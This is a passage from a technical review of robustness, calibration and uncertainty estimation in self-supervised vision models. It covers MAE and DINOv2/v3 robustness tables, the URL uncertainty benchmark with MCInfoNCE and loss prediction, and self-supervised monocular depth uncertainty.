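| MAE | fine-tuned | 448 | 87.8 | 76.7 | 66.5 | 50.9 | 36.8 |
| DINOv2 | linear probe | 224 | 86.5 | 75.9 | 78.8 | 62.5 | 28.2 |
| DINOv2, re-tested in 2025 | linear probe | 448 | 87.3 | 81.7 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 24.1 |
| DINOv3 | linear probe | 512 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 19.6 |

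He and colleagues also trained supervised networks of the same designs. At the largest size, MAE was far ahead, with 68.2% on ImageNet-A against 33.1%, and they conclude that supervised training does much worse. That conclusion doesn't hold at the smallest size, where the supervised network had lower corruption error (45.8 against 51.7) and was about a point ahead on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, even though MAE was more accurate on ordinary images. MAE's robustness grew quickly with size, while that of the supervised networks hardly changed. He and colleagues note that large networks of this kind tend to overfit ImageNet when trained on its labels from scratch, so the gap at the largest size partly reflects a weak supervised baseline.

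Siméoni and colleagues compared DINOv3 with networks trained on images and their captions. The strongest of these, Perception Encoder, scored slightly higher than DINOv3 on ImageNet-A (89.0% against 86.9%) and on ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult photographs of objects (80.2% against 79.0%). DINOv3 had the lower error on corrupted images (19.6 against 22.7). The researchers say this is the first time a self-supervised model has matched models trained with labels or captions on image classification. Their results support the claim for caption-trained models, but the figures for label-trained networks come from another paper with a different test procedure.

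MAE and DINOv2 were released without calibration scores, and DINOv3's robustness table has none either. The reported results show that DINOv3 misclassifies 13% of ImageNet-A images, but not whether it makes those errors with high confidence.

### Image size and choice of classifier

Testing DINOv2 on larger images raised its ImageNet-A accuracy from 75.9% to 81.7%. The scores in each model's own paper suggest a gain of 11.0 points from DINOv2 to DINOv3, but Siméoni and colleagues found a gain of only 5.2 points when they compared the two models themselves. More than half of the apparent gain therefore comes from the change in test image size. Larger images also raised MAE's ImageNet-A accuracy by 8.5 points, but they increased its corruption error by 3.

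"Linear probe" can mean different procedures. Oquab and colleagues tried 52 combinations of learning rate, number of layers and way of summarising the patches, and kept the one that scored best on ImageNet's validation images. Siméoni and colleagues trained their probe on a single summary vector from the network's output.

The choice between probing and fine-tuning matters far more. Oquab and colleagues tested MAE's largest network with a linear probe, at the same image size that He and colleagues had used for fine-tuning:

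| MAE, largest network, image size 224 | Linear probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 10.2% | 68.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 34.4% | 64.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 21.9% | 49.6% |
| ImageNet-C (error) | 61.4 | 33.8 |

The two procedures differ by 10 points on ordinary images and 58 points on ImageNet-A. MAE is the least robust model tested in the DINOv2 paper, but in its own paper it beats the best earlier results by a wide margin.

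For other networks, fine-tuning can reduce robustness. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared the two procedures on ten datasets with a shift. On average, fine-tuning was about 2 percentage points more accurate than a linear probe on familiar data and about 7 points less accurate on shifted data. In their explanation, the network's features change early in fine-tuning to suit the new classification layer, which starts with random weights. This change mainly affects images like those in the training set, so the features of other images no longer fit the resulting classifier.

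Kumar and colleagues' warning about fine-tuning applies to networks whose features suit a linear classifier. This describes DINOv2 but not MAE, so DINOv2 would be the more interesting test. Oquab and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 and gained 2 points on ordinary ImageNet images. They published no scores on shifted images for the fine-tuned version, so it is unknown whether fine-tuning made it less robust.

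A probe may still be the better guide for a developer who only wants to choose between models. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (Marks, Knott and colleagues, 2024) compared how well different test procedures predict a self-supervised model's accuracy on other datasets. Linear and nearest-neighbour probes on the original data were the best predictors on average, though an average can hide exceptions such as MAE.

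### Pre-training images that resemble the test images

ImageNet-A and the other variants count as shifted because the final classifier was trained only on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but the encoder beneath it may have been trained on very different images. MAE's encoder was trained only on ImageNet photographs, which include few paintings or sketches. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on huge collections from the web, where both are common. This difference in training data may explain part of their lead on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

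Oquab and colleagues also selected web images that resembled those in existing datasets. For each ImageNet training photograph, they retrieved the 32 web images with the most similar embeddings, which gave 41 million images. They applied the same method to the larger ImageNet-22k collection, which gave another 57 million, and added the 14 million images of ImageNet-22k itself. These three sets make up 79% of the 142 million pre-training images.

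To avoid training on test images, DINOv2's developers removed web images that were near-duplicates of benchmark images, and they did not use ImageNet-A, -R, -C or -Sketch to retrieve training images. DINOv2 is therefore unlikely to have trained on many copies of the test images, but it did train on a great many images of the same kinds of object.

In the same paper, Oquab and colleagues tested how much the selection matters by training the same network for equally long on four collections and evaluating each version with a linear probe. Places205 tests scene recognition, and iNaturalist 2021 tests recognition of plant and animal species.

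| Pre-training images | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | iNaturalist 2021 | Places205 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 142 million random web images | 83.3 | 59.4 | 76.4 | 67.2 |
| 142 million selected images | 85.8 | 73.9 | 86.4 | 67.6 |
| ImageNet-22k | 85.9 | 73.5 | 85.6 | 67.0 |
| ImageNet-22k without the 1,000 ImageNet classes | 85.3 | 70.3 | 85.1 | 66.5 |

Selecting the images raised accuracy by 2.5 points on ImageNet and 14.5 points on ImageNet-A. A robustness score can therefore depend heavily on which unlabelled images the developers collected, even when accuracy on ordinary images changes little. Class overlap explains only a small part of the ImageNet-A gain, because removing ImageNet's classes from ImageNet-22k lowered accuracy there by only 3.2 points. Selection also raised accuracy by 10 points on iNaturalist, which Oquab and colleagues had kept out of the retrieval, so it did more than prepare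 the network for particular benchmarks.

Pre-training on the selected collection instead of ImageNet-22k raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.4 points, so the extra web images helped little. When both were pre-trained on ImageNet-22k, DINOv2's largest network scored 73.5% and DINOv2's predecessor, iBOT, scored 41.5%. Most of that improvement must come from the new training recipe and the larger network.

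Siméoni and colleagues trained DINOv3 on images selected from a pool of about 17 billion public Instagram images, along with several public datasets including ImageNet. They chose one part of the pool for balanced coverage of its content and another for similarity to existing datasets. One training batch in ten consisted only of ImageNet photographs. With 4,096 images per batch and a million training steps, this amounts to about 320 passes through ImageNet.

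The developers tested the two ways of selecting images separately, in shorter training runs. Retrieval raised accuracy on ImageNet from 84.8% to 86.7% but barely changed it on ObjectNet (70.3% to 70.7%). Balanced coverage helped less on ImageNet (85.4%) and more on ObjectNet (72.3%). These differences are small, and only one network was trained on each collection, but they suggest that choosing images similar to ImageNet mainly helps on ImageNet, while choosing varied images helps on more unusual photographs.

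### Calibration of newer and older classifiers

The release papers don't report calibration, so the evidence comes from other studies. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) measured the ECE of six ImageNet classifiers, three recent (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) and three older (Swin Transformer, Vision Transformer and ResNet). They used 15 groups with equal numbers of predictions and tested on ImageNet, 19 corruptions at five strengths, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A.

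Only two of the six networks, BEiT and EVA, were trained with self-supervised learning, and EVA fits the term only loosely. BEiT learned to predict the codes that a separately trained network assigned to hidden image patches. EVA learned to predict CLIP's features for hidden patches, and CLIP had learned from captions. The original ConvNeXt and the three older networks learned from labels. The study therefore compares newer training with older training and can't isolate the effect of self-supervision.

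On ordinary ImageNet images, the newer classifiers were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094, while the Vision Transformer had 81.8% and 0.038. ConvNeXt was underconfident, meaning it was right more often than its confidence implied. The calibration ranking changed under distribution shift. As corruption grew stronger, ECE rose for the older networks and fell for the newer ones. On ImageNetV2, it rose by 0.016–0.051 for the older networks and fell by 0.022–0.037 for the newer ones.

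A classifier's ECE can fall under shift just because the classifier was under-confident on ordinary images, since accuracy usually drops faster than confidence when images change. A lower ECE is therefore not enough to show that it handles unfamiliar images better. Suppose both classifiers below lose 12 points of accuracy and 6 points of confidence under a moderate shift, and a further 20 and 10 points under a severe one. If a classifier is over-confident at every confidence level, or under-confident at every level, its ECE is the gap between its accuracy and its average confidence.

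| | Cautious classifier: accuracy, confidence | ECE | Overconfident classifier: accuracy, confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 86%, 77% | 0.09 | 82%, 86% | 0.04 |
| Moderate shift | 74%, 71% | 0.03 | 70%, 80% | 0.10 |
| Severe shift | 54%, 61% | 0.07 | 50%, 70% | 0.20 |

In these invented figures, the shift affects both classifiers in exactly the same way. The cautious one starts out underconfident, so the shift at first brings its confidence closer to its accuracy. A larger shift makes it overconfident too.

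Hekler and colleagues give this explanation themselves, but their results suggest that it is incomplete. The newer networks also moved less towards overconfidence than the older ones, and ConvNeXt stayed under-confident even under severe shift. If ConvNeXt learned from labels, its result suggests that this behaviour does not require pre-training without labels.

This under-confidence may come from the final training on labelled data. The MAE fine-tuning recipe of He and colleagues includes label smoothing, which discourages complete confidence, and mixup, which blends two images and their labels. Their supervised training recipe also includes both. They turned mixup off for linear probes because such measures generally hurt a probe's performance. The same encoder could therefore be under-confident after fine-tuning and overconfident with a linear probe, although none of these papers tests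 this.

Correcting under-confidence can make calibration worse on heavily corrupted images. Temperature scaling, fitted on ordinary images, cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. It does this by raising an under-confident classifier's confidence, which removes the margin that would otherwise offset over-confidence under shift. At the two highest corruption strengths, it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 compared with no correction. This agrees with Ovadia and colleagues' results but not with Xiao and colleagues' results on text. A developer who expects heavily corrupted images should fit the temperature on such images, or at least check it on them.

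The pattern may not hold outside ImageNet. Hekler and colleagues found that, on four sets of medical images, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whether the design was old or new.

### What average accuracy leaves out

ECE and accuracy both summarise a whole test set. They leave out what happened to each image, which matters when a system acts only on confident predictions. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, matched each classifier's prediction for an original image with its prediction for the altered version. Each pair falls into one of five groups:

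- right both times;
- right, then wrong;
- wrong, then right;
- wrong both times with the same answer;
- wrong both times with different answers.

The loss of accuracy equals the share of images whose classification changes from right to wrong minus the share that changes from wrong to right. If 2 of 100 images go from right to wrong and none goes the other way, accuracy falls by 2 points. It also falls by 2 points if 12 images go wrong and 10 become right, but the classifier in that case is much less stable.

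In an example from Wei and colleagues, a system accepts predictions with a confidence of at least 0.8 and sends the rest to a person. It classifies two images correctly, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6. After the images are changed, one prediction is right at 0.6 and the other is wrong at 0.8. If the image that had 0.9 is still classified correctly, it now goes to a person, so the system has lost a correct automatic decision. If that image is now classified wrongly, the system accepts a mistake where it previously accepted a correct answer. Accuracy and ECE are the same in both cases, so readers can't distinguish them from a table of averages.

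Keeping the individual results can also help developers predict which images will fail in real conditions. Wei and colleagues tested 44 classifiers, including self-supervised ones, on photographs that had been displayed on a screen or printed and then photographed again. They ranked correctly classified images by the average probability that a classifier gave to the true label under artificial corruptions. Under mild conditions, the 20% of images with the lowest averages included 67% of the failures on screens and 45% of those on prints. Ranking by confidence on the original image found 58% and 36%. The corruption ranking therefore did better, but it still missed more than half of the print failures. These figures are averages over all 44 classifiers, so they don't show whether the method works equally well for self-supervised ones.

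### Which layer the probe uses

A probe on the last layer can also understate what a network has learned. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each of which produces several intermediate results before its final output. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on eight of these results in every block. They tested 15 image models from four families on 18 datasets. Two families, DINOv2 and DINOv3, are self-supervised. The others are supervised Vision Transformers and AIMv2, which learned to predict both image patches and text.

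The output of the last block, the usual choice, was often not the best one. For the 307-million-parameter versions, using the best location instead raised accuracy by an average of 2.4 points for DINOv2 and 1.7 points for DINOv3. These gains are upper limits because Odonnat and colleagues picked the best location using the test results. They therefore also tried one fixed alternative, the feed-forward activation, which is an intermediate result inside the last block. It raised accuracy by 1.3 points for DINOv2 and 0.4 points for DINOv3.

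The choice of evaluation method can reverse a ranking. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs with natural shifts, DINOv2 beat DINOv3 by 70.1% to 67.1% with the usual probe, but DINOv3 led by 72.9% to 72.2% with the fixed alternative.

Where the classifier took its features from in the network mattered more when the test was harder. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, choosing a better location gained almost nothing for either DINO model. When Odonnat and colleagues trained the classifier on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested it on corrupted ones, the possible gain grew with the strength of the corruption, and the best layer moved earlier in the network. Last-layer probes may therefore underrate networks most on the kinds of images used in robustness tables. The size of this effect in the DINOv2 and DINOv3 tables is uncertain, since Odonnat and colleagues averaged the vectors of all patches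 and the release papers used other summaries. The feed-forward activation is also a longer vector than the block's output, so part of its advantage may come from giving the classifier more numbers.

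## Confidence that carries over to new image datasets: the URL benchmark

Linear probes and fine-tuning both require labelled examples of the classes a system will be used on. A developer with a new collection of bird photographs may have none but still want to know which images the network has handled badly. An ImageNet classifier gives probabilities only for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which leave out most bird species. It gives no probability for the missing species, so the developer can't compare confidence with accuracy on them or compute ECE.

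The Uncertainty-aware Representation Learning (*URL*) benchmark, proposed by Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues (2023), tests whether a model's uncertainty estimates carry over to new image datasets. For each image, the model has to supply an embedding $e(x)$ and a number $u(x)$, which should be higher when the embedding is less trustworthy. The researchers train the model on one "upstream" dataset and test it on "downstream" datasets with other classes. *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision* (2024) points out that this goes further than the corruption tests of Ovadia and colleagues, because the classes change along with the images.

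### Nearest neighbours in place of class probabilities

The benchmark counts an embedding as correct if it lies next to the embedding of another image from the same class. The test has four steps:

1. The network embeds every image in the downstream dataset and gives each one an uncertainty.
2. For each image, a program finds the other image with the most similar embedding.
3. If the two images have the same class label, the embedding counts as a success, and otherwise as a failure. The share of successes is Recall@1.
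4. The program computes the AUROC with which the uncertainties separate failures from successes. Kirchhof and colleagues call this the R-AUROC.

If $y_i$ is the class of image $i$ and $\mathrm{nn}(i)$ is its nearest neighbour among the $N$ images, then

$$\text{Recall@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[y_i = y_{\mathrm{nn}(i)}\bigr]$$

Suppose a dataset has five images. Two are failures, with uncertainties of 0.8 and 0.3, and three are successes, with uncertainties of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Recall@1 is 3/5, or 0.6. Pairing each failure with each success gives six pairs. The failure at 0.8 has a higher uncertainty than all three successes, and the failure at 0.3 has a higher uncertainty than two of them, so five of the six pairs are in the right order and the R-AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

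Kirchhof and colleagues chose a ranking measure because the chance of an error depends on the task, such as the number of classes, and nobody knows the task during pre-training. A developer can later use some labelled data to convert the ranking into probabilities.

The R-AUROC depends on which mistakes a model makes, so it has to be read together with Recall@1. Mistakes are easier to detect when a model fails only on pictures too blurred to recognize than when it also confuses similar species.

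A wrong embedding doesn't necessarily make the prediction wrong in every downstream task, as Kirchhof and colleagues argue it does. A nearest-neighbour search compares whole vectors, whereas a trained classifier can pick out the parts that matter for its task, so it may classify an image correctly even if the image's nearest neighbour belongs to another class. Their evidence is that Recall@1 and classification accuracy are highly correlated across models, but this doesn't show that the search and the classifier fail on the same images.

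### Training, tuning and test data

The upstream dataset is ImageNet. The downstream datasets are CUB-200-2011 (photographs of 200 bird species), CARS196 (photographs of 196 car models), and Stanford Online Products (product photographs from eBay). Kirchhof and colleagues tested on half the classes of each downstream dataset and validated on a quarter. They left the remaining quarter unused because models were not allowed to train on downstream images.

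The URL benchmark tested every method on two networks, ResNet-50 and a medium-sized vision transformer, ViT-Medium. For each combination, it ran ten searches for good settings and kept the version with the highest R-AUROC on the validation classes, provided its Recall@1 was at least 0.1. It then repeated the best version with three random seeds and averaged the results over the three datasets. The experiments took 3.2 years of computing time on a single graphics processor.

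### Eleven ways to estimate uncertainty

| Group | Methods | Where the uncertainty comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Baselines | ordinary classifier; InfoNCE | entropy of the ImageNet class probabilities; length of the embedding vector |
| Probabilistic embeddings | MCInfoNCE, ELK, nivMF, HIB, HET-XL | spread of a distribution around the embedding (for HET-XL, sometimes class entropy) |
| Direct estimates | loss prediction; SNGP | the network's forecast of its own loss; entropy from a classifier with a Gaussian-process output |
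| Ensembles | several output layers; Monte Carlo dropout | entropy of the averaged predictions, or disagreement between them |

SimCLR is based on the contrastive loss InfoNCE. InfoNCE and MCInfoNCE are the only methods in the table whose losses use no labels.

Loss prediction treats uncertainty as a forecast. A small extra network receives the embedding and predicts how large the classification loss will be for that image. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the classification loss and $\lambda$ is a weight, training minimises

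$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\bigl(u(x) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}\bigr)^2$$

The second term treats $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ as a constant. Otherwise the network could make the predicted loss match the actual loss by changing its classifications. Training requires labels to compute the classification loss, but at test time the method produces an uncertainty estimate for any image.

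The ensemble differs from the one that held up best in the tests by Ovadia and colleagues. To save computing time, Kirchhof and colleagues put ten output layers on one shared network instead of training separate networks, so a poor result here is only weak evidence about full ensembles.

### How MCInfoNCE learns uncertainty without labels

*Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Oh, 2023) introduced MCInfoNCE, which uses probabilistic embeddings for images that could show more than one thing. An ordinary encoder represents a blurred photograph of an animal as a single point, even when several species are possible, while a probabilistic embedding spreads it over a region.

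The encoder outputs a direction $\mu(x)$ and a concentration $\kappa(x)$. Together they define a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which resembles a bell curve on the surface of a sphere:

$$p(z \mid x) = C(\kappa)\, e^{\kappa\,\mu^{\top} z}$$

where $C(\kappa)$ makes the total probability 1. A large $\kappa$ keeps nearly all the probability close to $\mu$, and a small one spreads it widely, so the uncertainty is $1/\kappa$.

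Training uses the same matching problem as SimCLR, but with random draws from these distributions in place of fixed embeddings. Let $z_k$ be the $k$-th draw for one distorted copy of an image, $z_k^{+}$ the draw for its partner, and $z_{m,k}^{-}$ the draws for $M$ other images. Up to a constant, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\exp(t\, z_k^{\top} z_k^{+})}{\exp(t\, z_k^{\top} z_k^{+}) + \sum_{m=1}^{M}\exp(t\, z_k^{\top} z_{m,k}^{-})}$$

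where $t$ controls how close two vectors must be to count as a match. For a clear photograph, the encoder can predict where the partner will be, and a narrow distribution gives the lowest loss. For an ambiguous one, a narrow distribution often misses the partner altogether, so it is better to spread the draws. The encoder can therefore learn $\kappa$ without anyone telling it which images are ambiguous.

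Kirchhof and colleagues prove that the encoder that minimises this loss recovers the correct $\kappa$, and the correct $\mu$ up to a rotation of the sphere, if it has enough other images to compare against. The proof assumes that each image comes from a hidden vector, that these vectors are spread evenly over a sphere, and that the true uncertainty has the von Mises–Fisher shape. Real photographs won't satisfy these assumptions exactly, but in controlled experiments the method still gave sensible results when the assumed shape was wrong.

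The URL paper prints a slightly different loss, which takes the logarithm for each draw before averaging. If one draw gives the true partner a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the original version averages the probabilities to 0.5, for a loss of 0.69, while the URL version averages the two losses to get 1.20. The URL version therefore penalises occasional misses much more heavily, and the proof does not cover it. The benchmark also used 16 draws per image, while the original experiments used 512.

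### Results

MCInfoNCE had the highest R-AUROC, at 0.569, and loss prediction was almost equal, at 0.568. MCInfoNCE apparently reached its score with ResNet-50 and loss prediction with ViT-Medium, since Kirchhof and colleagues list each method among the three best only for that network. Both scores are close to chance. Given one failure and one success, these models assign the higher uncertainty to the failure about 57% of the time.

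For comparison, Kirchhof and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier on some of the images from the downstream test classes and tested it on the rest, where it reached 0.68. Embeddings carried over much better than uncertainties. When they tuned the models for Recall@1 instead, the best transferred ResNet-50 reached 0.48, compared with 0.54 for one trained on the downstream classes.

An ordinary classifier trained on about two labelled examples per downstream class matched the R-AUROC of the best of the eleven methods. That meant labelling roughly 200 photographs each for the bird and car datasets, but 22,636 for the product dataset, which has many thousands of classes. A developer who can label about two images per class therefore gains little from the 2023 methods.

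The ordinary classifier and the ensembles did poorly, even though most of the models had an R-AUROC above 0.7 on ImageNet. Across all the models and settings, the rank correlation between R-AUROC on ImageNet and on the downstream datasets was 0.09, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. A developer can therefore learn almost nothing about how good a model's uncertainty estimates will be on new classes from how good they are on familiar ones.

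A cropping test was more informative. Cropping usually removes information, so a good model should be less certain about the cropped image than about the original. The share of ImageNet images for which a model was less certain about the crop had a rank correlation of 0.54 with its downstream R-AUROC. The test needs no labels, but it can't distinguish between the best models, because one method, ELK, passed it on 99% of images with the vision transformer.

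Better uncertainty often came with worse embeddings. In 14 of the 22 combinations of method and network, the settings with the best R-AUROC had a much lower Recall@1 than the settings with the best Recall@1. For HIB on ViT-Medium, for example, a gain of 0.01 in R-AUROC came with a drop of 0.21 in Recall@1. Loss prediction did well on both measures, with a Recall@1 of 0.53 compared with 0.57 for the best method.

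### Agreement with human uncertainty

Kirchhof and colleagues tested whether the R-AUROC reflects anything beyond nearest neighbours on five further datasets in which several people had labelled each image. One is CIFAR-10H, which has many labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. The others contain images of sea-floor animals, pigs, turkeys and plants. The researchers measured human uncertainty as the entropy of each image's labels, which is high when people disagree.

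For each model, they computed how closely its uncertainties followed the human ones. Across models, this agreement had a rank correlation of 0.80 with R-AUROC on the same five datasets. The correlation is between two ways of scoring models, not between any one model's uncertainties and those of people. It suggests that a benchmark with one label per image can substitute for a more expensive one with many labels per image, at least for ranking models.

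### Why it is not a test of OOD detection

The downstream images come from outside the training distribution, and the R-AUROC compares their uncertainty scores with one another. This differs from OOD detection, which only requires unfamiliar images to get higher scores than familiar ones.

Suppose a model assigns an uncertainty of 0.1 to every ImageNet photograph and 0.9 to every photograph in a bird dataset. It separates the two datasets perfectly, so its OOD detection AUROC is 1. But its R-AUROC on the bird dataset is 0.5, because it gives clear and blurry photographs the same uncertainty.

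In the experiments, the ordinary classifier was poor on URL but among the best at out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which here meant telling the downstream datasets from ImageNet. The length of InfoNCE's embeddings reached an AUROC of 0.73 on that task. Kirchhof and colleagues explain that these networks tend to give shorter vectors to images in which they detect fewer features, and that short vectors lead to nearly even class probabilities. Loss prediction and most probabilistic embeddings were weaker at OOD detection. The researchers conclude that URL depends mainly on aleatoric uncertainty, caused for example by blur or an awkward camera angle, and that OOD detection depends on epistemic uncertainty.

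A deployed system may need both abilities. On an equal mix of ImageNet and downstream images, the ranking of most methods was closer to the OOD ranking than to the URL ranking. Models make more mistakes on the downstream images, so telling the two sources apart already identifies many of the errors. SNGP and HET-XL did well on the mix too, which makes them more attractive for such a system than they appear from their URL scores alone.

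### How label-free the best method was

Kirchhof and colleagues describe MCInfoNCE as unsupervised, and its loss uses no labels. However, they started every network in the benchmark from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, to save computing time, and they don't say whether that pre-training used labels.

The benchmark very probably used models pretrained with labels. Its code builds on timm, a widely used library of image models. A page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts trained networks, describes timm's ViT-Medium as a classifier trained first on ImageNet-12k, a larger labelled collection, and then on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes. Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.a1_in1k* describes a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet, although the benchmark may have used different ResNet-50 weights.

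The shared starting point matters more because MCInfoNCE's published learning rate on ResNet-50 was more than a hundred times lower than on ViT-Medium, so the network behind the best score may have stayed close to its starting weights. Sharing a starting point doesn't make the comparison between the methods unfair, but the result shows only that MCInfoNCE can add a useful uncertainty score to a network that has probably already learned from labels. It doesn't show whether a network trained without labels from the beginning would do as well. Testing that would require repeating the run from random weights or from a checkpoint such as SimCLR's.

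The tuning also used labels. The researchers selected each model by its R-AUROC on validation classes that differed from the test classes but came from the same three datasets. A developer with no labelled birds could not do this and would probably end up with a worse model. The ten search runs per method may also have favoured methods with few settings. Kirchhof and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed good combinations for SNGP, which has many settings.

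### An uncertainty module trained once and reused

*Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues, 2024) improved loss prediction so that developers could download an uncertainty module along with a pre-trained network. In the 2023 version, the uncertainty loss also changed the shared network and gradually worsened its classifications, so the researchers had to stop training early. The 2024 version freezes the network and trains only the module.

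Freezing also saves computation, because the program can store the embeddings and reuse them. For a large vision transformer, training the module took 2 hours 26 minutes on one processor, compared with 18 days for the earlier procedure. The savings let the researchers train on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes.

The module no longer predicts the size of the loss. It only learns to rank images. If $x_1$ is the image with the higher classification loss in a pair, training minimises

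$$\max\bigl(0,\; 0.1 - (u(x_1) - u(x_2))\bigr)$$

which is 0 once the harder image has an uncertainty at least 0.1 higher. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign and would reward the wrong order, but the accompanying text describes this version.)

Kirchhof and colleagues tested the module on twelve datasets not used to train it. They also tested a simple alternative, the entropy of the ImageNet-21k classifier's probabilities.

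| R-AUROC on unseen datasets | Uncertainty module | Classifier entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Objects (Caltech 101) | 0.758 | 0.808 |
| Cat and dog breeds (Oxford Pets) | 0.740 | 0.724 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.739 | 0.716 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.706 | 0.696 |
| Scenes (SUN) | 0.691 | 0.697 |
| Flowers (Oxford Flowers) | 0.659 | 0.679 |
| Textures | 0.649 | 0.610 |
| Birds (CUB) | 0.626 | 0.608 |
| Products (Stanford Online Products) | 0.607 | 0.591 |
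| Cars (CARS196) | 0.589 | 0.554 |
| Plants (Treeversity) | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.495 | 0.524 |

On URL's three datasets, the module averaged 0.608, higher than any method in the 2023 benchmark. That is more than halfway from chance to the 0.68 achieved by the classifier trained on the downstream classes, although the networks were different. The module did best on datasets that resemble ImageNet-21k and no better than chance on house numbers.

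Much of the improvement seems to come from the larger labelled dataset. The plain classifier entropy averages 0.584 on the same three datasets, which also beats every 2023 method. Over all twelve datasets, the two columns average 0.652 and 0.648. Without the larger dataset, freezing the network and changing the loss raised the R-AUROC by only 0.021, which was less than the variation between runs. The stronger argument for the module is that it is much smaller than the classifier's output layer, which has 17 million parameters for the base-sized network, and that adding it leaves the network's embeddings unchanged.

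The module's uncertainties reflect how ambiguous an image is, but not whether it is unfamiliar. They rose when the researchers blurred images, covered parts of them, zoomed in or added noise. They also separated ImageNet photographs that human annotators had found ambiguous from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.701. But they separated ImageNet-21k images from images in unseen datasets with an AUROC of only 0.503, which is about chance. Kirchhof and colleagues count this as an advantage, because every image in a new dataset is unfamiliar, and giving them all high uncertainties would hide which ones are more ambiguous. However, a sharp picture of something the network has never learned about can get a low uncertainty, so a developer who expects such pictures needs a separate OOD detector.

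Uncertainty estimates with scores of this size can reduce errors in image search. On Oxford Pets, the nearest neighbour was the wrong breed for 22.8% of images. Rejecting the most uncertain 10% of queries lowered the error rate to 19.6%, which implies that about half of the rejected queries would have been errors, compared with fewer than a quarter in a random selection. Also removing the most uncertain 10% of images from the searchable collection lowered the error rate to 16.3%.

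The 2024 module is not self-supervised either, because its network learned from labels and the module learned from that network's classification loss. Kirchhof and colleagues left other kinds of pre-training to future work. The URL paper describes a version of Recall@1 that would suit such pre-training, in which an embedding counts as correct if a crop of an image lies closest to the image it came from. Developers could compute this score on unlabelled photographs, although it would not show whether the network confuses two similar species.

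## Depth from a single camera: uncertainty and corruption tests

A depth network estimates the distance to the object at each pixel of a photograph. People can't label these distances by hand, and measuring them takes LiDAR, an expensive laser sensor. Self-supervised training is attractive because it teaches the network the final task directly, with no linear probe or fine-tuning on labels afterwards. But the network outputs distances rather than classes, so the uncertainty scores for classifiers don't apply.

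### Learning depth by predicting another view

Suppose a camera takes two pictures of a street from slightly different positions. Near objects shift more between the pictures than distant ones. If a program knows the depth of a pixel $p_t$ in the first picture, it can calculate where the same point appears in the second:

$$p_s = K\,T\,D(p_t)\,K^{-1}p_t$$

Here $D(p_t)$ is the depth, $K$ describes the camera's optics and $T$ describes the movement between the two positions. During training, the network predicts the depths, the program rebuilds the first picture from the colours in the second, and the loss measures how much the rebuilt picture differs from the real one.

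The two pictures can come from a stereo pair of cameras, whose relative position is known, or from consecutive video frames. With video, a second network has to estimate the camera's movement. Video also does not determine the scale, because doubling every depth and the camera's movement gives the same pictures. Researchers therefore rescale each predicted depth map so that its median matches the median of the true depths before scoring it, so the published errors for video-trained networks exclude mistakes in overall scale.

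The method assumes that the scene stands still and that surfaces look equally bright from both camera positions. A car driving ahead at the camera's speed stays in the same place in the picture, as a very distant object would, so a wrong depth gives the best reconstruction. Reflections break the second assumption because they change with the viewpoint. Many depths reconstruct a blank wall equally well. Monodepth2, the open-source method that most of the studies below build on, is designed to ignore moving objects in training, but *UM-Depth* (Um, Kim and colleagues, 2025) still describes moving and textureless regions as a problem.

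### Eleven estimates of uncertainty

Poggi, Aleotti and colleagues (2020), in *On the uncertainty of self-supervised monocular depth estimation*, compared 11 ways of estimating the uncertainty of each pixel's depth. They trained Monodepth2 on KITTI, a collection of about 42,000 stereo pairs from 61 drives, using video, stereo pairs or both, and checked the depths against LiDAR. The estimates were:

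- the difference between the depth maps for an image and its mirror image;
- the spread of eight predictions, which came from an ensemble, snapshots of one training run, or Monte Carlo dropout;
- an extra output of the network, trained to forecast the reconstruction error, to give the width of a probability distribution, or to do the latter by self-teaching;
- four combinations, in which the members of an ensemble or the snapshots each predicted a width too.

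To train the width $u$, Poggi and colleagues minimised a negative log-likelihood. If $e$ is the reconstruction error at a pixel, the loss is

$$\frac{e}{u} + \log u$$

which is lowest when $u = e$. With an error of 0.2, for example, the loss is −0.61 at $u = 0.2$, −0.30 at $u = 0.1$ and −0.42 at $u = 0.4$. The network therefore learns to give a large $u$ where it expects a large error. However, $e$ is an error in the picture and not in the depth. With video, it may also come from a wrong estimate of the camera's movement.

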